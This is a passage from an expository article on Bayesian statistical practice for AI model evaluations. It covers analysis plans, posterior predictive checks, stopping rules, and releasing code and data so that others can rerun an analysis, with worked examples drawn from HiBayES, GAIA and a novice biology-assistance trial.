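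Suppose a model always passes 50 of a benchmark's 100 questions and always fails the other 50. Its benchmark accuracy is 50% with no uncertainty, because rerunning the same questions would give the same score. But its generalized accuracy is uncertain, because a different sample of 100 questions might have contained more of the kind it can answer. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%, and more attempts at the same questions would not narrow it.

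The choice can also determine whether an analysis finds a difference between two models. Suppose a second model always passes 55 of the 100 questions: 40 that the first model also passes and 15 that the first model fails. The second model is certainly better on this benchmark. For the wider population of questions, the estimated gap is still 5 points, but its standard error is about 5 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −5 to +15. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

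An evaluator who sees the scores first can therefore pick an estimand that shows a difference or one that hides it. The work of Keller and colleagues shows that the choice of statistical model matters too. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes the core HiBayES model, gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals require more assumptions about the data. NIST wants evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose those assumptions, and a plan also records when they did so.

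### What a plan for an AI evaluation would freeze

The table sketches an illustrative plan for evaluating one AI model on 50 dangerous tasks, with ten attempts at each, and analyzing the results with a hierarchical model.

| Item | Example entry | What the evaluator can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Average success rate over all tasks of the kind these 50 represent, at a stated reasoning effort | Switch to the 50 tasks alone because the interval is narrower |
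| Exclusions | Drop and repeat a run only if the test environment crashes before the model acts; count every other unfinished run as a failure | Discard an unwelcome success as a fault |
| Model code | The analysis file and its commit hash, an identifier that changes whenever the file does | Try several likelihoods and report one |
| Priors | A formula for each, plus the alternatives for the sensitivity analysis | Switch to a prior under which the claim passes |
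| Sampler settings | Software version, chains, warm-up, draws to keep, random seed | Rerun with new seeds until a borderline result passes |
| Diagnostic limits | The highest acceptable R-hat, the lowest acceptable effective sample size and the number of divergences that triggers the fallback | Excuse a warning because the answer looks right |
| Fallback | Rerun once with longer chains and smaller steps; if the fit fails again, report the failure and make no claim | Replace the model with one that happens to give a better result |
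| Decision rule | The claim passes if the probability of an average below 10% exceeds 95%, calculated once, after all 500 attempts | Move the threshold or stop at a favourable moment |

The exclusion rule in this example is debatable. Counting unfinished runs as failures makes it easier to support a claim that a model cannot do something. A cautious evaluator might give those runs a larger budget, or recalculate the result with all of them counted as successes. A reviewer who sees the plan in advance can ask for either.

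Version-control software calculates a commit hash from the contents of the files. An evaluator can publish the hash alone before the evaluation and release the code afterwards, and anyone can then confirm that the code matches the hash. This is useful when the code would reveal details of a dangerous task.

Evaluators can still revise a planned analysis if, for example, they discover that the model fits badly. The FDA asks for an explanation of such deviations. The plan lets readers see that the analysis changed and compare the result with the one the original analysis would have given.

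### Testing the code on simulated data

An evaluator can write the analysis code and test it on simulated data before the first real attempt. The FDA recommends such simulations for complex models, to check that the sampler is reliable.

One such test, simulation-based calibration, checks whether the code calculates the posterior correctly. It has five steps:

1. Draw a value for each unknown, such as the success rate, from the prior.
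2. Use the likelihood to simulate a set of results from those values.
3. Run the analysis code on the simulated results and keep, say, 99 posterior draws, spaced far enough apart in the chain to be nearly independent.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws fall below the true value from step 1.
5. Repeat the whole process several hundred times.

If the code is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, because the true value and the 99 posterior draws all follow the same distribution given the simulated data. Too many counts near both 0 and 99 mean that the posteriors are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean that they are too wide. Too many towards only one end mean that the estimates are too high or too low.

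Suppose a mistake in the code loads every row of data twice. The analysis then treats 500 attempts as 1,000, and its intervals are about 30% too narrow. The chains still converge, and nothing in the output looks wrong. But in simulations, the 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 83% of the time, and the counts would bunch at both ends.

Code that ignores the data and returns the prior would still pass the test, because the true values also came from the prior. The test also can't detect an unsuitable prior or likelihood, because the simulation and the analysis share the same assumptions. An evaluator can look for unsuitable assumptions by simulating data that break one of them, for example by letting attempts at the same task share a cause of failure.

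**Operating characteristics** describe how often a planned evaluation would reach right and wrong conclusions. In the running example, with a uniform prior and 28 attempts, the claim passes if every attempt fails. A model whose true success rate is exactly 10% would do that in 0.9^28, or 5.2%, of evaluations. To meet the 2.5% limit that is standard in drug trials, the evaluator would need 36 straight failures.

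The other kind of error, failing a safe model, is more common here. A model with a true rate of 2% is well below the danger line, yet the claim would pass in only 57% of evaluations. FDA suggests also calculating Bayesian power, which here is the probability that the claim passes, averaged over a prior. If the true rates of safe models are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, a safe model would pass only 33% of the time. An evaluator who learns this beforehand can plan more attempts and let the model succeed occasionally without failing the evaluation.

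FDA also distinguishes the analysis prior, which the final analysis will use, from design priors, which generate the true values in the simulations. If true rates follow the uniform prior, 95.3% of the models that pass have a true rate below 10%. If half the models have a true rate of 8% and half have 12%, only 78% of those that pass are below 10%. The evaluator uses the same formula in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the true rates of the models being tested. FDA recommends trying several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones.

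For a hierarchical model, the evaluator has to estimate these figures by simulating whole evaluations and running the full analysis on each. An estimated error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 100 simulations and about 0.7 points with 1,000.

### A replication that failed its checks

*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* used frozen simulations and computational gates, which are checks that a fitted model must pass before its results count. The study compared an AI system's agreement with human readers under two annotation workflows. One question was whether the difference between the workflows is easier to estimate than the level of agreement in each.

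To test this, the study generated 100 datasets for each of eight scenarios that broke an assumption of the analysis. It generated all 800 before fitting any models, and the fitting code had no access to the true values. The study then divided the error in the estimated difference by the average error in the two levels. The criterion for success, set before fitting, was a median ratio of at most 0.5 across 16 combinations of model and scenario, with at least 12 ratios below 1. The median was 0.295, and 14 ratios were below 1.

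Both exceptions came from a scenario in which the relationship between the AI's answers and the human ones differed by workflow. In that scenario, both models' 95% intervals for the difference missed the true value in all 100 datasets. The study reports this plainly, but the overall criterion was still met. Fixing a criterion in advance prevents the analyst from loosening it later, but doesn't show that it was strict enough.

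Each fit had to pass checks on divergences, R-hat and effective sample size. For the simpler model, 33 fits failed because of divergences, and all passed after a retry. Only one replication never passed. It came from the other model and had an R-hat of about 1.08 and an effective sample size of about 51 from 20,000 draws. The study did not replace it.

Because the study disclosed the omission, readers can work out how much it could matter. In the affected scenario, the intervals for one of the agreement levels contained the true value in 82 of 99 datasets, or 82.8%. The missing dataset could have changed that figure only to 82% or 83%. The gates are harder to assess. The account of the computation lists the three measures but not their limits, and it describes the failed replication, but not the gates, as prespecified. Readers therefore can't tell whether an R-hat of 1.08 failed a rule set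 beforehand.

### A trial with a planned answer and an unplanned one

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked with harmless materials on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

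The primary outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed them (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759).

Hong and colleagues then fitted several Bayesian models to the results of all five tasks and chose a hierarchical one by cross-validation, which scores models on how well they predict held-out results. Under this model, access to language models multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by an estimated 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the probability of any improvement is 85.5%.

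The two results are compatible, partly because they concern different estimands. The planned analysis compared how many people finished a sequence of three tasks, while the figure of 1.42 is a prediction for new people on a new task. For the core sequence, the hierarchical model estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model pools information across tasks, and the group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. So few people finished the sequence that the planned analysis provided little evidence either way, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.24 to 2.62.

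The estimate of 1.42 is a good starting point for another trial, but it is weaker evidence than the same number would have been from a planned analysis. Hong and colleagues call the analysis post-hoc in the abstract, report that the other models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, and have released the code for both the planned and the post-hoc analyses. Cross-validation also left them less room to pick a model for the size of its effect. But they had set no success criterion for this analysis, and 85.5% would have missed a 95% threshold.

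The trial also shows why plans need room for amendments. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and a detailed analysis plan after it started. The plan replaced the original significance test, which relies on large samples, because too few people had succeeded. They also lowered the success threshold for one task after the laboratory work ended. Changes this late would ordinarily look suspicious, but these are credible because the analysts didn't yet know which participants had used language models.

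AI evaluators rarely analyze results blind, because scores usually arrive with the model's name attached. A colleague could provide some blinding by hiding the names until the analysis code is final. This works for comparisons between models, but a claim about a single model needs an analysis plan fixed before the first run, because the scores alone reveal the answer.

Even a careful plan can rest on a wrong assumption. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the other group would complete the core tasks. Completion was so rare that they later calculated the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Simulations with pessimistic completion rates, which the FDA's advice would call for, could have revealed the problem in advance.

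### Whether the stopping rule matters

A plan usually fixes the number of attempts as well. Many Bayesian statisticians consider this unnecessary, because the reason for stopping does not affect the posterior.

Suppose two evaluators each record 1 success and 44 failures. The first planned 45 attempts. The second recalculated the posterior after every attempt and stopped as soon as the claim that the success rate is below 10% passed. The second evaluator's success must have come within the first 28 attempts, because 28 straight failures would have ended the test. The likelihood is therefore 45θ(1 − θ)^44 for the first evaluator and 28θ(1 − θ)^44 for the second. The constants 45 and 28 cancel when the posterior is normalized. With a uniform prior, both evaluators get Beta(2, 45) and a 95.2% probability that the rate is below 10%. Kruschke lists a related benefit of Bayesian analysis, which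 is that credible intervals, unlike confidence intervals, don't depend on which tests the analyst intended to run.

The operating characteristics depend on the stopping rule. The table gives the chance that the claim passes under three rules, all with a uniform prior and a 95% threshold.

| True success rate | Exactly 28 attempts | Exactly 88 attempts | Check after every attempt, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
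| 1% | 75% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 24% | 55% | 65% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| 15% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Checking the results constantly more than doubles the chance of passing a model that is exactly at the danger threshold. It also passes more of the safe models and often saves money by requiring fewer attempts.

A Bayesian can reply that the 12.4% assumes a true rate of 10%, when nobody knows the true rate. The claim is made only when the posterior probability that the true rate is below 10% exceeds 95%. If true rates follow the prior, then at least 95% of the models that pass have true rates below 10%, whatever the stopping rule. This is correct, but it depends on the prior resembling the true rates of the models that evaluators test. FDA accommodates both positions. It asks for a success criterion at each point where a trial could stop, but asks for control of the overall false-positive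 rate only in trials that calibrate their criteria to it. An AI evaluator can do much the same by writing the stopping rule into the plan and simulating it.

The argument about stopping rules applies only if the evaluator reports every attempt and the prior and likelihood don't depend on the results. It doesn't justify choosing between priors after seeing the data. Kruschke accepts that many of the selection biases familiar from significance testing can affect Bayesian analyses too.

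With a uniform prior, 20 attempts can never support the claim, so a model with a true rate of 10% cannot pass. If the evaluator is willing to switch to Beta(½, ½) after 20 straight failures, that model passes 12.2% of the time. Planning to use Beta(½, ½) from the start would give the same 12.2%, but the evaluator would have known the figure in time to add more attempts.

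## The case for revising the model after checking it against the data

An analysis plan can commit an evaluator to a bad statistical model. If the plan specifies a binomial likelihood and the tasks turn out to differ enormously in difficulty, following it gives an interval that is far too narrow. Statisticians who write about the "Bayesian workflow", meaning everything an analyst does around the calculation of a posterior, want the analyst to fit a model, look for features of the data that it fails to reproduce, revise it and fit it again. They don't expect anyone to choose the right model at the first attempt. The report should then describe the models tried and the revisions made, instead of presenting the last model as if it had been the only one.

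Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017) describe practical Bayesian analysis as a repeated process of building, fitting, checking and expanding models. *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020) applies the same process to epidemics, and divides model criticism into troubleshooting before the fit, checks on the computation, and checks on the fitted model. *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis* (2024) traces the idea to work from the 1970s. It adds that analysts start with a simpler model and build up because the ideal model, even when existing knowledge suggests one, may be too complicated to fit and debug directly.

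Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2026) give the latest full statement of this case in *Bayesian Workflow book*, which they describe as "not a checklist or cookbook". They want to bring out the tacit knowledge that published papers and textbooks often overlook. In an AI evaluation, that would include which likelihoods the evaluator tried and rejected before choosing the published one.

### How a posterior predictive check works

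Analysts look for faults in a fitted model mainly with posterior predictive checks. If the model describes the data well, then data simulated from it should resemble the real data. The check has four steps:

1. Draw one set of parameter values, such as the success rate, from the posterior.
2. Use the likelihood to simulate a complete dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. Calculate a test quantity T for the simulated dataset. T is a single number that captures a feature of interest, such as the highest success rate on any task.
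4. Repeat this a few thousand times and compare the simulated values of T with the value in the real data.

A plot of the simulated values with the observed one marked on it is often enough. The numerical summary is the posterior predictive p-value,

p = P(T(simulated) ≥ T(observed) | data),

which the analyst estimates as the share of simulated datasets whose T is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that the real data have more of the feature than the model can plausibly produce, and a value near 1 means that they have less. A value in between means only that this T reveals no conflict. It is not the probability that the model is correct.

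### A model with the right average and the wrong spread

In a hypothetical evaluation, an AI model attempts each of 20 tasks ten times and passes 100 of the 200 attempts. The evaluator fits a binomial model with a uniform prior and one success rate shared by all tasks. The posterior is Beta(101, 101), which has a mean of 50% and a 95% interval of about 43% to 57%.

The results for individual tasks look nothing like 50%. The AI model passed all ten attempts at seven tasks, failed all ten at another seven, and passed exactly five at each of the remaining six. That makes 14 tasks with ten identical outcomes. If the success rate were 50% on every task, the probability of ten identical outcomes on a given task would be

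2 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.002,

so the evaluator should expect about 0.04 such tasks among 20. Allowing for the posterior uncertainty in the shared rate raises that to only about 0.05. In 4,000 simulated datasets, the evaluator would almost certainly never see one with more than three. The p-value for 14 is zero for all practical purposes, and the model is wrong.

A different test quantity would have missed this. If T is the total number of passes, the p-value is about 0.52, because the evaluator fitted the shared rate to that total. The p-value would also be close to 0.5 if the AI model had passed 60 attempts or 140, so checking the total, or equivalently the mean, cannot reveal a poor fit here.

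How much the fault matters depends on the estimand. For the average success rate over all tasks of this kind, the 95% interval should run from roughly 30% to 70%, nearly three times as wide as the binomial interval. For the average on these 20 tasks alone, it should run from about 46% to 54%, which is narrower than the binomial interval.

A beta-binomial model can reproduce this pattern. It draws a separate success rate for each task from a beta distribution with mean μ and concentration φ, then simulates the attempts. A small φ puts most success rates near 0% or 100%, and a large φ puts them all near μ, so the model approaches the binomial as φ grows. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) uses this property to test how well predictive checks detect a binomial model fitted to beta-binomial data.

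Moderate variation is harder to detect than the extreme variation in the example. If μ is 50% and φ is 10, 95% of tasks have true success rates between 21% and 79%, which is still a wide spread. Yet in about 65% of evaluations with 20 such tasks, no task would have ten identical outcomes. The variance of the number of passes per task is a better test quantity here, because the binomial model predicts 2.5 and the true value is 4.5. Evaluators should therefore check several quantities and choose ones that bear on the claim.

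### What happened with GAIA

Luettgau and colleagues faced this problem in practice when they analysed 11,650 observations from GAIA. A plot showed success rates clustered at 0 and 1, so they expected a binomial model to fit poorly and tried a beta-binomial one. They compared it with a binomial model and a "null" model that leaves out reasoning effort, using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data. The beta-binomial model scored best, and they recommend it for agentic evaluations in general.

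They changed the likelihood after looking at the data and explained why, as the workflow literature recommends. But WAIC only ranks the candidates, so the best of three poor models would still come first. Readers can't tell from the ranking whether the beta-binomial model reproduces the clusters at 0 and 1 that were the reason for choosing it. A posterior predictive check could show whether it does, using the number of all-pass and all-fail results as the test statistic T.

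The HiBayES paper mentions such checks only in passing, as an additional way to assess convergence. This misclassifies them, because convergence concerns whether the MCMC draws represent the posterior. In the 20-task example, the posterior is computed exactly, without a sampler, and the model still fails its check.

A check would also help clarify what the comparison tested. The paper's text describes the binomial model as not estimating a success probability for each task, but the printed formula includes a task effect. If the formula is right, the binomial model already allowed for hard and easy tasks. The beta-binomial model added extra variation for each combination of AI model, task and reasoning setting, such as when one AI model always passes a task that another always fails.

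Luettgau and colleagues treat the winning model's better score against the null model as evidence that reasoning effort matters. But the winning model adds both a reasoning effect and a beta-binomial likelihood, and either could explain the better score. A fourth candidate, beta-binomial without the reasoning effect, would have separated the two effects. The direct estimates of the reasoning effects for o3-mini and o1 are better evidence, because all but one of their 95% intervals exclude zero.

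### Passing a check by eye

The HiBayES software includes a posterior predictive check. According to its *Checkers* page, the software plots the observed data against simulated data, and the user approves or rejects the fit. Unlike the checks on R-hat, effective sample size and divergences, this check has no numerical threshold, so two users can judge the same plot differently. An outsider who is told only that the model "passed" therefore learns very little.

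The default plot makes this worse because it is a kernel density estimate (KDE), a smooth curve drawn through the data. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* that such curves tend to over-smooth and can hide sudden steps and hard limits in the data. Success rates have hard limits at 0 and 1, where the GAIA results cluster.

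How the data are grouped matters even more. If each row is one attempt, every value is a pass or a fail, so the real and simulated curves match whenever the overall success rates match. In the 20-task example, that plot would show an almost perfect fit, and a user would approve the binomial model. If each row holds the number of passes on one task, the plot makes the model's poor fit obvious.

Säilynoja and colleagues say they have often seen students and modellers use a standard plot without realizing that it was useless or misleading for their data. They propose that software should test the plot itself. For each observation, the software calculates the share of the plotted density that lies below it. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the plot represents the data faithfully. If they are not, the software can suggest another kind of plot. They often prefer a quantile dot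 plot, which shows the distribution as 100 dots, each standing for 1% of it. They also point out that no single visual or numerical check reveals every fault in a model.

Evaluators can turn some checks into automatic tests. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) turns published modelling advice into such tests. In one test for count data, the model passes if the observed number of zeros falls inside the highest-density interval of the simulated numbers. HiBayES lets users write their own checks, so an evaluator could add a similar one for tasks with identical outcomes and set its limit before testing a new AI model. Automatic tests only catch faults that somebody anticipated, so evaluators still need the plots.

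### A log of the models tried

The table shows a possible log for the 20-task example, assuming the evaluator wants to claim a 95% probability that the average success rate on tasks of this kind is below 60%. The figures are approximate.

| Statistical model | Expected tasks with ten identical outcomes (14 observed) | 95% interval for the average over similar tasks | Probability that the average is below 60% | Decision |
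|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success rate for all tasks | 0.05 | 43% to 57% | 99.8% | Dropped: no variation between tasks |
| A separate rate for each task, each with a uniform prior | 7 | None, because nothing links these tasks to new ones | None | Dropped: too few identical outcomes |
| Beta-binomial | 14 | 30% to 70% | 84% | Kept |
| Three kinds of task: always passes, always fails, passes half the time | 14 | 31% to 69% | 85% | Kept as a comparison |

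The claim passes easily under the first model and fails under both models that fit. The model in the second row fits poorly even though it gives each task its own rate. After ten passes in ten attempts, a uniform prior still gives only a 52% chance that the next ten attempts will all pass, so the simulated data contain about half as many identical outcomes as the real data. Nobody would have proposed the last model before seeing the results, but it is useful because it gives nearly the same answer as the beta-binomial model, so the exact shape of the beta distribution hardly matters.

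A reader who has only the third row can't tell that the choice of model decided the outcome. A report should therefore include:

- each test quantity, why it matters for the claim, and whether the evaluator chose it before or after seeing the results
- the observed value of each quantity, with a plot of the simulated values
- every model fitted to the data, with its answer to the main question and the reason for keeping or dropping it
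- any informal look at the data that led to a change, such as the plot of GAIA success rates

Some evaluations already publish part of this. In the trial of novices doing laboratory work, Hong and colleagues fitted four models to the pass/fail results. Two treated the five tasks independently, and two pooled information across tasks. One model in each pair also allowed for differences in skill between participants. The paper gives the cross-validation results in a table, so readers can compare the chosen model with the alternatives.

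*In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026), a study of how faithfully language models turn text into diagrams, publishes its posterior predictive plots for two types of error and for overall quality. The observed counts fall within the simulated ranges, but those ranges are wide because the sample is small. The study rightly treats the plots only as consistency checks, since the data are unlikely to contradict a model that predicts such a wide range of outcomes.

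Software can keep much of the log automatically. For example, the HiBayES package from Luettgau and colleagues can put data, code, fitted models and diagnostics under version control. But evaluators drop most models while exploring the data, before they start using the package, so its log will miss those models.

### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check compares the data with simulations from a model already fitted to the same data, so the simulations resemble the real data more than they should. When a model is correct, a well-calibrated p-value is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of datasets. Li and Huggins (2022) explain in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* that posterior predictive p-values tend to bunch in the middle instead, and the check misses faults that it should detect. They think this makes plots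 suspect too, even when nobody calculates a p-value. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) makes the same diagnosis.

The objection is correct. Fitting and checking the model on the same data makes the check too lenient, so a pass is weak evidence for the model. But a bad failure, such as 14 against an expected 0.05, is still convincing evidence against it.

The usual remedy is to hold out data. The evaluator fits the model to one part of the data, uses it to simulate the other part, and compares T between the simulated and actual values. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) describes this as a prior predictive check on new data, using the posterior from the first part as the prior. Li and Huggins prove that if the model is correct, the p-values from such a split become well calibrated as the dataset grows.

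With nested data, checking a claim about new tasks calls for holding out whole tasks. In the 20-task example, the evaluator could fit the binomial model to ten tasks and predict the average success rate on the other ten. The model implies that the two averages will typically differ by about 7 percentage points, but with tasks this varied the typical difference is about 20. A two-sided test at the 5% level would reject the model about half the time, even though T is the mean, which could never fail the ordinary check. If the evaluator instead held out five attempts from every task, comparing the means would again fail to detect the misfit, because both halves would contain the same tasks.

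Holding out data leaves fewer results for fitting the model. Li and Huggins also show that when a model can match the average value of T, a single split may miss the fault however large the dataset is. They offer a second design that works better for large datasets and subtle faults. With 20 expensive tasks, the ordinary check with well-chosen test quantities is a sensible start because it requires nothing extra and catches the worst errors.

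### Revision as a way to choose the answer

Every revision also gives the evaluator another chance at a favourable result. An evaluator could stop at the first model in the table to support the 60% claim, or go on to the third to argue against it. This can happen without dishonesty, because people look harder for faults in a model when they dislike its result.

Refusing to revise the model can also bias the result. In this example, the unrevised model supports the claim only because it ignores the differences between tasks, and a plan that allowed no changes would have left that mistake in the analysis. The evaluator needs a way to revise the model without steering the result.

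Publishing every model lets readers see whether the answer changed as the model was revised, but it relies on honesty, since an evaluator can delete a fit without mentioning it. Held-out tasks offer more protection if the evaluator revises the model on one set of tasks and calculates the claimed result only once, on the other set. However, this leaves fewer tasks for that calculation. With ten tasks instead of 20, the interval for the average is about 40% wider.

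AI evaluators have an easier option that drug companies usually lack, because they often have results from older AI systems on the same tasks. They can fit, check and revise the statistical model on those results for as long as they like, then freeze the likelihood, priors, test quantities and limits in an analysis plan before running the new system. The new system's results, which decide the claim, then play no part in the choice of model. This approach would suit the HiBayES package, which its developers built partly to turn an evaluation plan into a pipeline for repeated evaluations.

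The new system may behave differently from the old ones. If older systems failed almost every attempt, their results give little information about how much success rates vary between tasks, and a stronger system might pass some of those tasks only occasionally. The plan should therefore include a posterior predictive check on the new results and specify what the evaluator will do if the model fails it. A reasonable rule is to publish the frozen model's answer beside a revised model's and label the second as post hoc. If the two agree, the poor fit made little difference to the claim. If they disagree, readers shouldn't accept the frozen model's answer, because that model doesn't fit the data, and should treat the revised answer as provisional until the evaluator has tested it on new tasks.

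## The case for releasing what is needed to rerun the analysis

When an evaluator publishes results from a frozen model and a revised one, readers can compare them properly only if they can run both models. Some people therefore think the standard should be an analysis that outsiders can download and run, not just a complete written report.

Advocates of release mainly argue that prose and formulas don't fully specify an analysis. Suppose a report gives the prior on an AI model's average log-odds of success as Normal(0, 0.1). In Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian analysis, the second number is the standard deviation, so 95% of the prior lies between success rates of 45% and 55%. In JAGS, an older program, the second number is the precision, or one divided by the variance. The standard deviation is then 3.2, and 95% of the prior lies between 0.2% and 99.8%. A reader who has the script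 can tell which one the evaluator meant. A script would also settle whether the binomial model in the GAIA analysis had a task effect, since the paper's text and formula conflict on this.

### What Kruschke asks analysts to post

The last step of BARG has eight items. Kruschke wants the analyst to name all the necessary software, explain where to get it and record the version numbers in the script. He prefers non-proprietary software where possible, since a reader without a licence can't rerun the analysis. The complete script and the data should go in a stable public repository with a persistent address, along with a readme file or overview to guide visitors.

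The code should be readable, with comments and sensible spacing, because anyone who wants to dispute an analysis has to find the line to change. The analyst should also post every other file the script uses. In an AI evaluation, these might include the program that turns raw logs into a table of attempts, the autograder's prompt and the list of excluded runs.

The analyst should then download everything to a different computer and check that it runs, because a line that loads a file from a folder on the analyst's own laptop will fail on anyone else's computer. Kruschke highlights this test and readable code as especially important.

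The other two items concern MCMC. If a run takes a long time, he suggests posting the chains so that readers can inspect them without repeating it. He also recommends setting the random number generator's seed to make the chains exactly reproducible.

People who evaluate AI models have an extra reason to post their data, because developers withdraw old models and nobody can then repeat the evaluation. Outsiders can still rerun the analysis if they have the table of results.

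### Why a seed is not enough

Computers generate "random" numbers with a deterministic formula, and the seed is the starting value. The same seed usually gives the same draws on the same machine with the same software, but it may give different draws if either changes.

One reason is that software changes. In 2019, version 3.6.0 of the statistics language R changed how its standard random sampling function works, so old scripts began to draw different samples from the same seed. Developers of MCMC software can also change how a sampler tunes itself during warm-up, which alters every later draw.

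Rerunning an analysis can also give slightly different results because computers usually keep about 16 significant digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Compilers can reorder a calculation, and some processors multiply and add in one step, rounding once instead of twice. A program that splits a sum across several processor cores may add the parts in whatever order they finish. Small discrepancies are common because the log-likelihood of an evaluation with thousands of attempts is a sum of thousands of terms.

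These discrepancies grow because each MCMC draw starts from the previous one. The sampler also makes many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to accept a proposed move. Eventually a difference in the sixteenth digit changes one of those decisions, and from then on the two chains visit different values. Neither chain is wrong, because both sample the same posterior.

Evaluators can release more than a seed:

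| Release | What stays the same in a rerun | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The random numbers, if the software is the same | Software versions, order of arithmetic |
| Lockfile, a list of the exact version of every package, including those that other packages rely on | The packages | Operating system, system libraries, sometimes the compiler, hardware |
| Container image, a file that bundles the packages with the operating system's libraries and tools | Nearly all the software | Processor or graphics chip, number of parallel threads |
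| Saved draws | The draws, and every summary calculated from them | Nothing, but the draws alone don't show that the stated model and data produced them |

An evaluator who uses a container should archive the image as well as the recipe for building it, because someone who follows the recipe five years later may get newer packages or find that some are no longer available.

Saved posterior draws are easy to post and very useful. Four chains of 2,000 draws for a statistical model with 200 unknowns take up about 13 megabytes. With that file, a reader can raise the danger threshold from 10% to 15%, or subtract one AI model's success rate from another's, without running a sampler.

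### How HiBayES keeps track of an analysis

The HiBayES package from Luettgau and colleagues runs in stages, and the first stages turn evaluation logs into a table of results. The package has built-in support for tracking its stages with DVC (Data Version Control), a free tool that extends the version-control program Git to large files.

DVC calculates a hash of each data file, stores the file outside Git and has Git track a small text file containing the hash. For a pipeline, it also records each stage's command and the hashes of its input and output files. If the analyst changes a prior, DVC can rerun the fit and everything that depends on it without repeating the log extraction. This makes it less likely that a published plot comes from an outdated fit.

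These records mainly help the evaluator's own team. An outsider who copies the repository gets the code and the hashes, but not the data if the evaluator keeps them in private storage. A reviewer who later receives the data can still use the hashes to confirm that the files are the right ones. DVC doesn't capture the operating system or the hardware, so a lockfile or container is still necessary.

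Evaluators can also withhold secret material and still release the rest of the pipeline. Evaluation logs normally contain the task text and the AI model's answers. An evaluator who can't publish the logs can still publish the processed table, and outsiders can run every later stage from that table.

### When a rerun counts as successful

Some steps of an analysis, such as applying exclusions, counting attempts or summarizing saved draws, involve no randomness. Rerunning them should give identical output, apart from rounding in the last digits.

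A new MCMC run should agree with the original to within Monte Carlo error, which comes from using a finite number of draws. Outsiders can't tell whether it does unless the evaluator reports that error. Suppose the evaluator had used MCMC to estimate the 89.1% probability in the running example, with an effective sample size of 10,000. The standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points for the estimate and about 0.44 points for the difference between two independent runs. A rerun that gave 89.7% would agree with the original, but if it gave 91%, the outsider should look for a difference in the data, the statistical model or the sampler. If both runs had an effective sample size of only 400, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, and 91% would be unremarkable.

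Releasing what is needed to rerun an analysis matters most when the result is near a threshold. After 28 straight failures, with a uniform prior, the exact probability that the success rate is below 10% is 95.3%. With an effective sample size of 2,000, about 27% of MCMC runs would put that probability below 95%, and a claim that requires at least 95% would fail in those runs. An effective sample size of 50,000 would cut that share to about 0.1%.

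A rerun can match the published numbers exactly and still repeat errors in the original analysis. Code that mistakenly loads every row twice will do so on any computer, and a seed that pushed a borderline claim over the threshold will probably do so again. An outsider should rerun the analysis with the published seed to check that the files are complete, then with several new seeds to check whether the result depends on the seed.

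### When the test questions are secret

AI evaluators often have good reasons not to publish their tasks. Developers may train new models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and some tasks contain information that could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. When an analyst can't post the data, Kruschke suggests posting dummy data of the same form so that others can check that the script works. The evaluator could also release a table of outcomes without the task text. Each row would list the AI model, a coded task identifier, the settings and the score for one attempt. Another option is to let a trusted reviewer see everything.

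| Release | Errors an outsider can find | Errors that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Code with dummy data | Code that crashes, differs from the written description or miscalculates the posterior | Anything specific to the real results, including a poor fit |
| Code with an outcome table | All of the above, plus wrong totals, a poor fit, and a claim that depends on one prior or on which recorded attempts count | Wrong answer keys, grading mistakes, broken tasks, attempts left out of the table |
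| Full access for a trusted reviewer | Potentially all of the above | Anything the reviewer didn't examine or the evaluator didn't keep |

In the hypothetical evaluation where an AI model passed 100 of 200 attempts at 20 tasks, an outsider with only dummy data could confirm that the code correctly fits a single success rate to all the tasks. They would need the real results to discover that a single rate describes those results very poorly. The dummy data should also include awkward cases such as crashed runs and missing scores, because otherwise the code may work on the dummy data but mishandle the real table.

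The outsider who had the outcome table would notice that 14 tasks each had ten identical outcomes, and would fit a beta-binomial model instead. Under that model, the claim that the average success rate is below 60% no longer passes.

The evaluator should identify each task by the same code for every AI model, so that outsiders can pair results on the same task and compare models more precisely. Random codes are safer than hashes of the task text, because anyone who suspects that a question is in the test could calculate its hash and look for it. To fit a hierarchical model, outsiders also need to know which tasks belong to the same domain, but the domains can have codes too.

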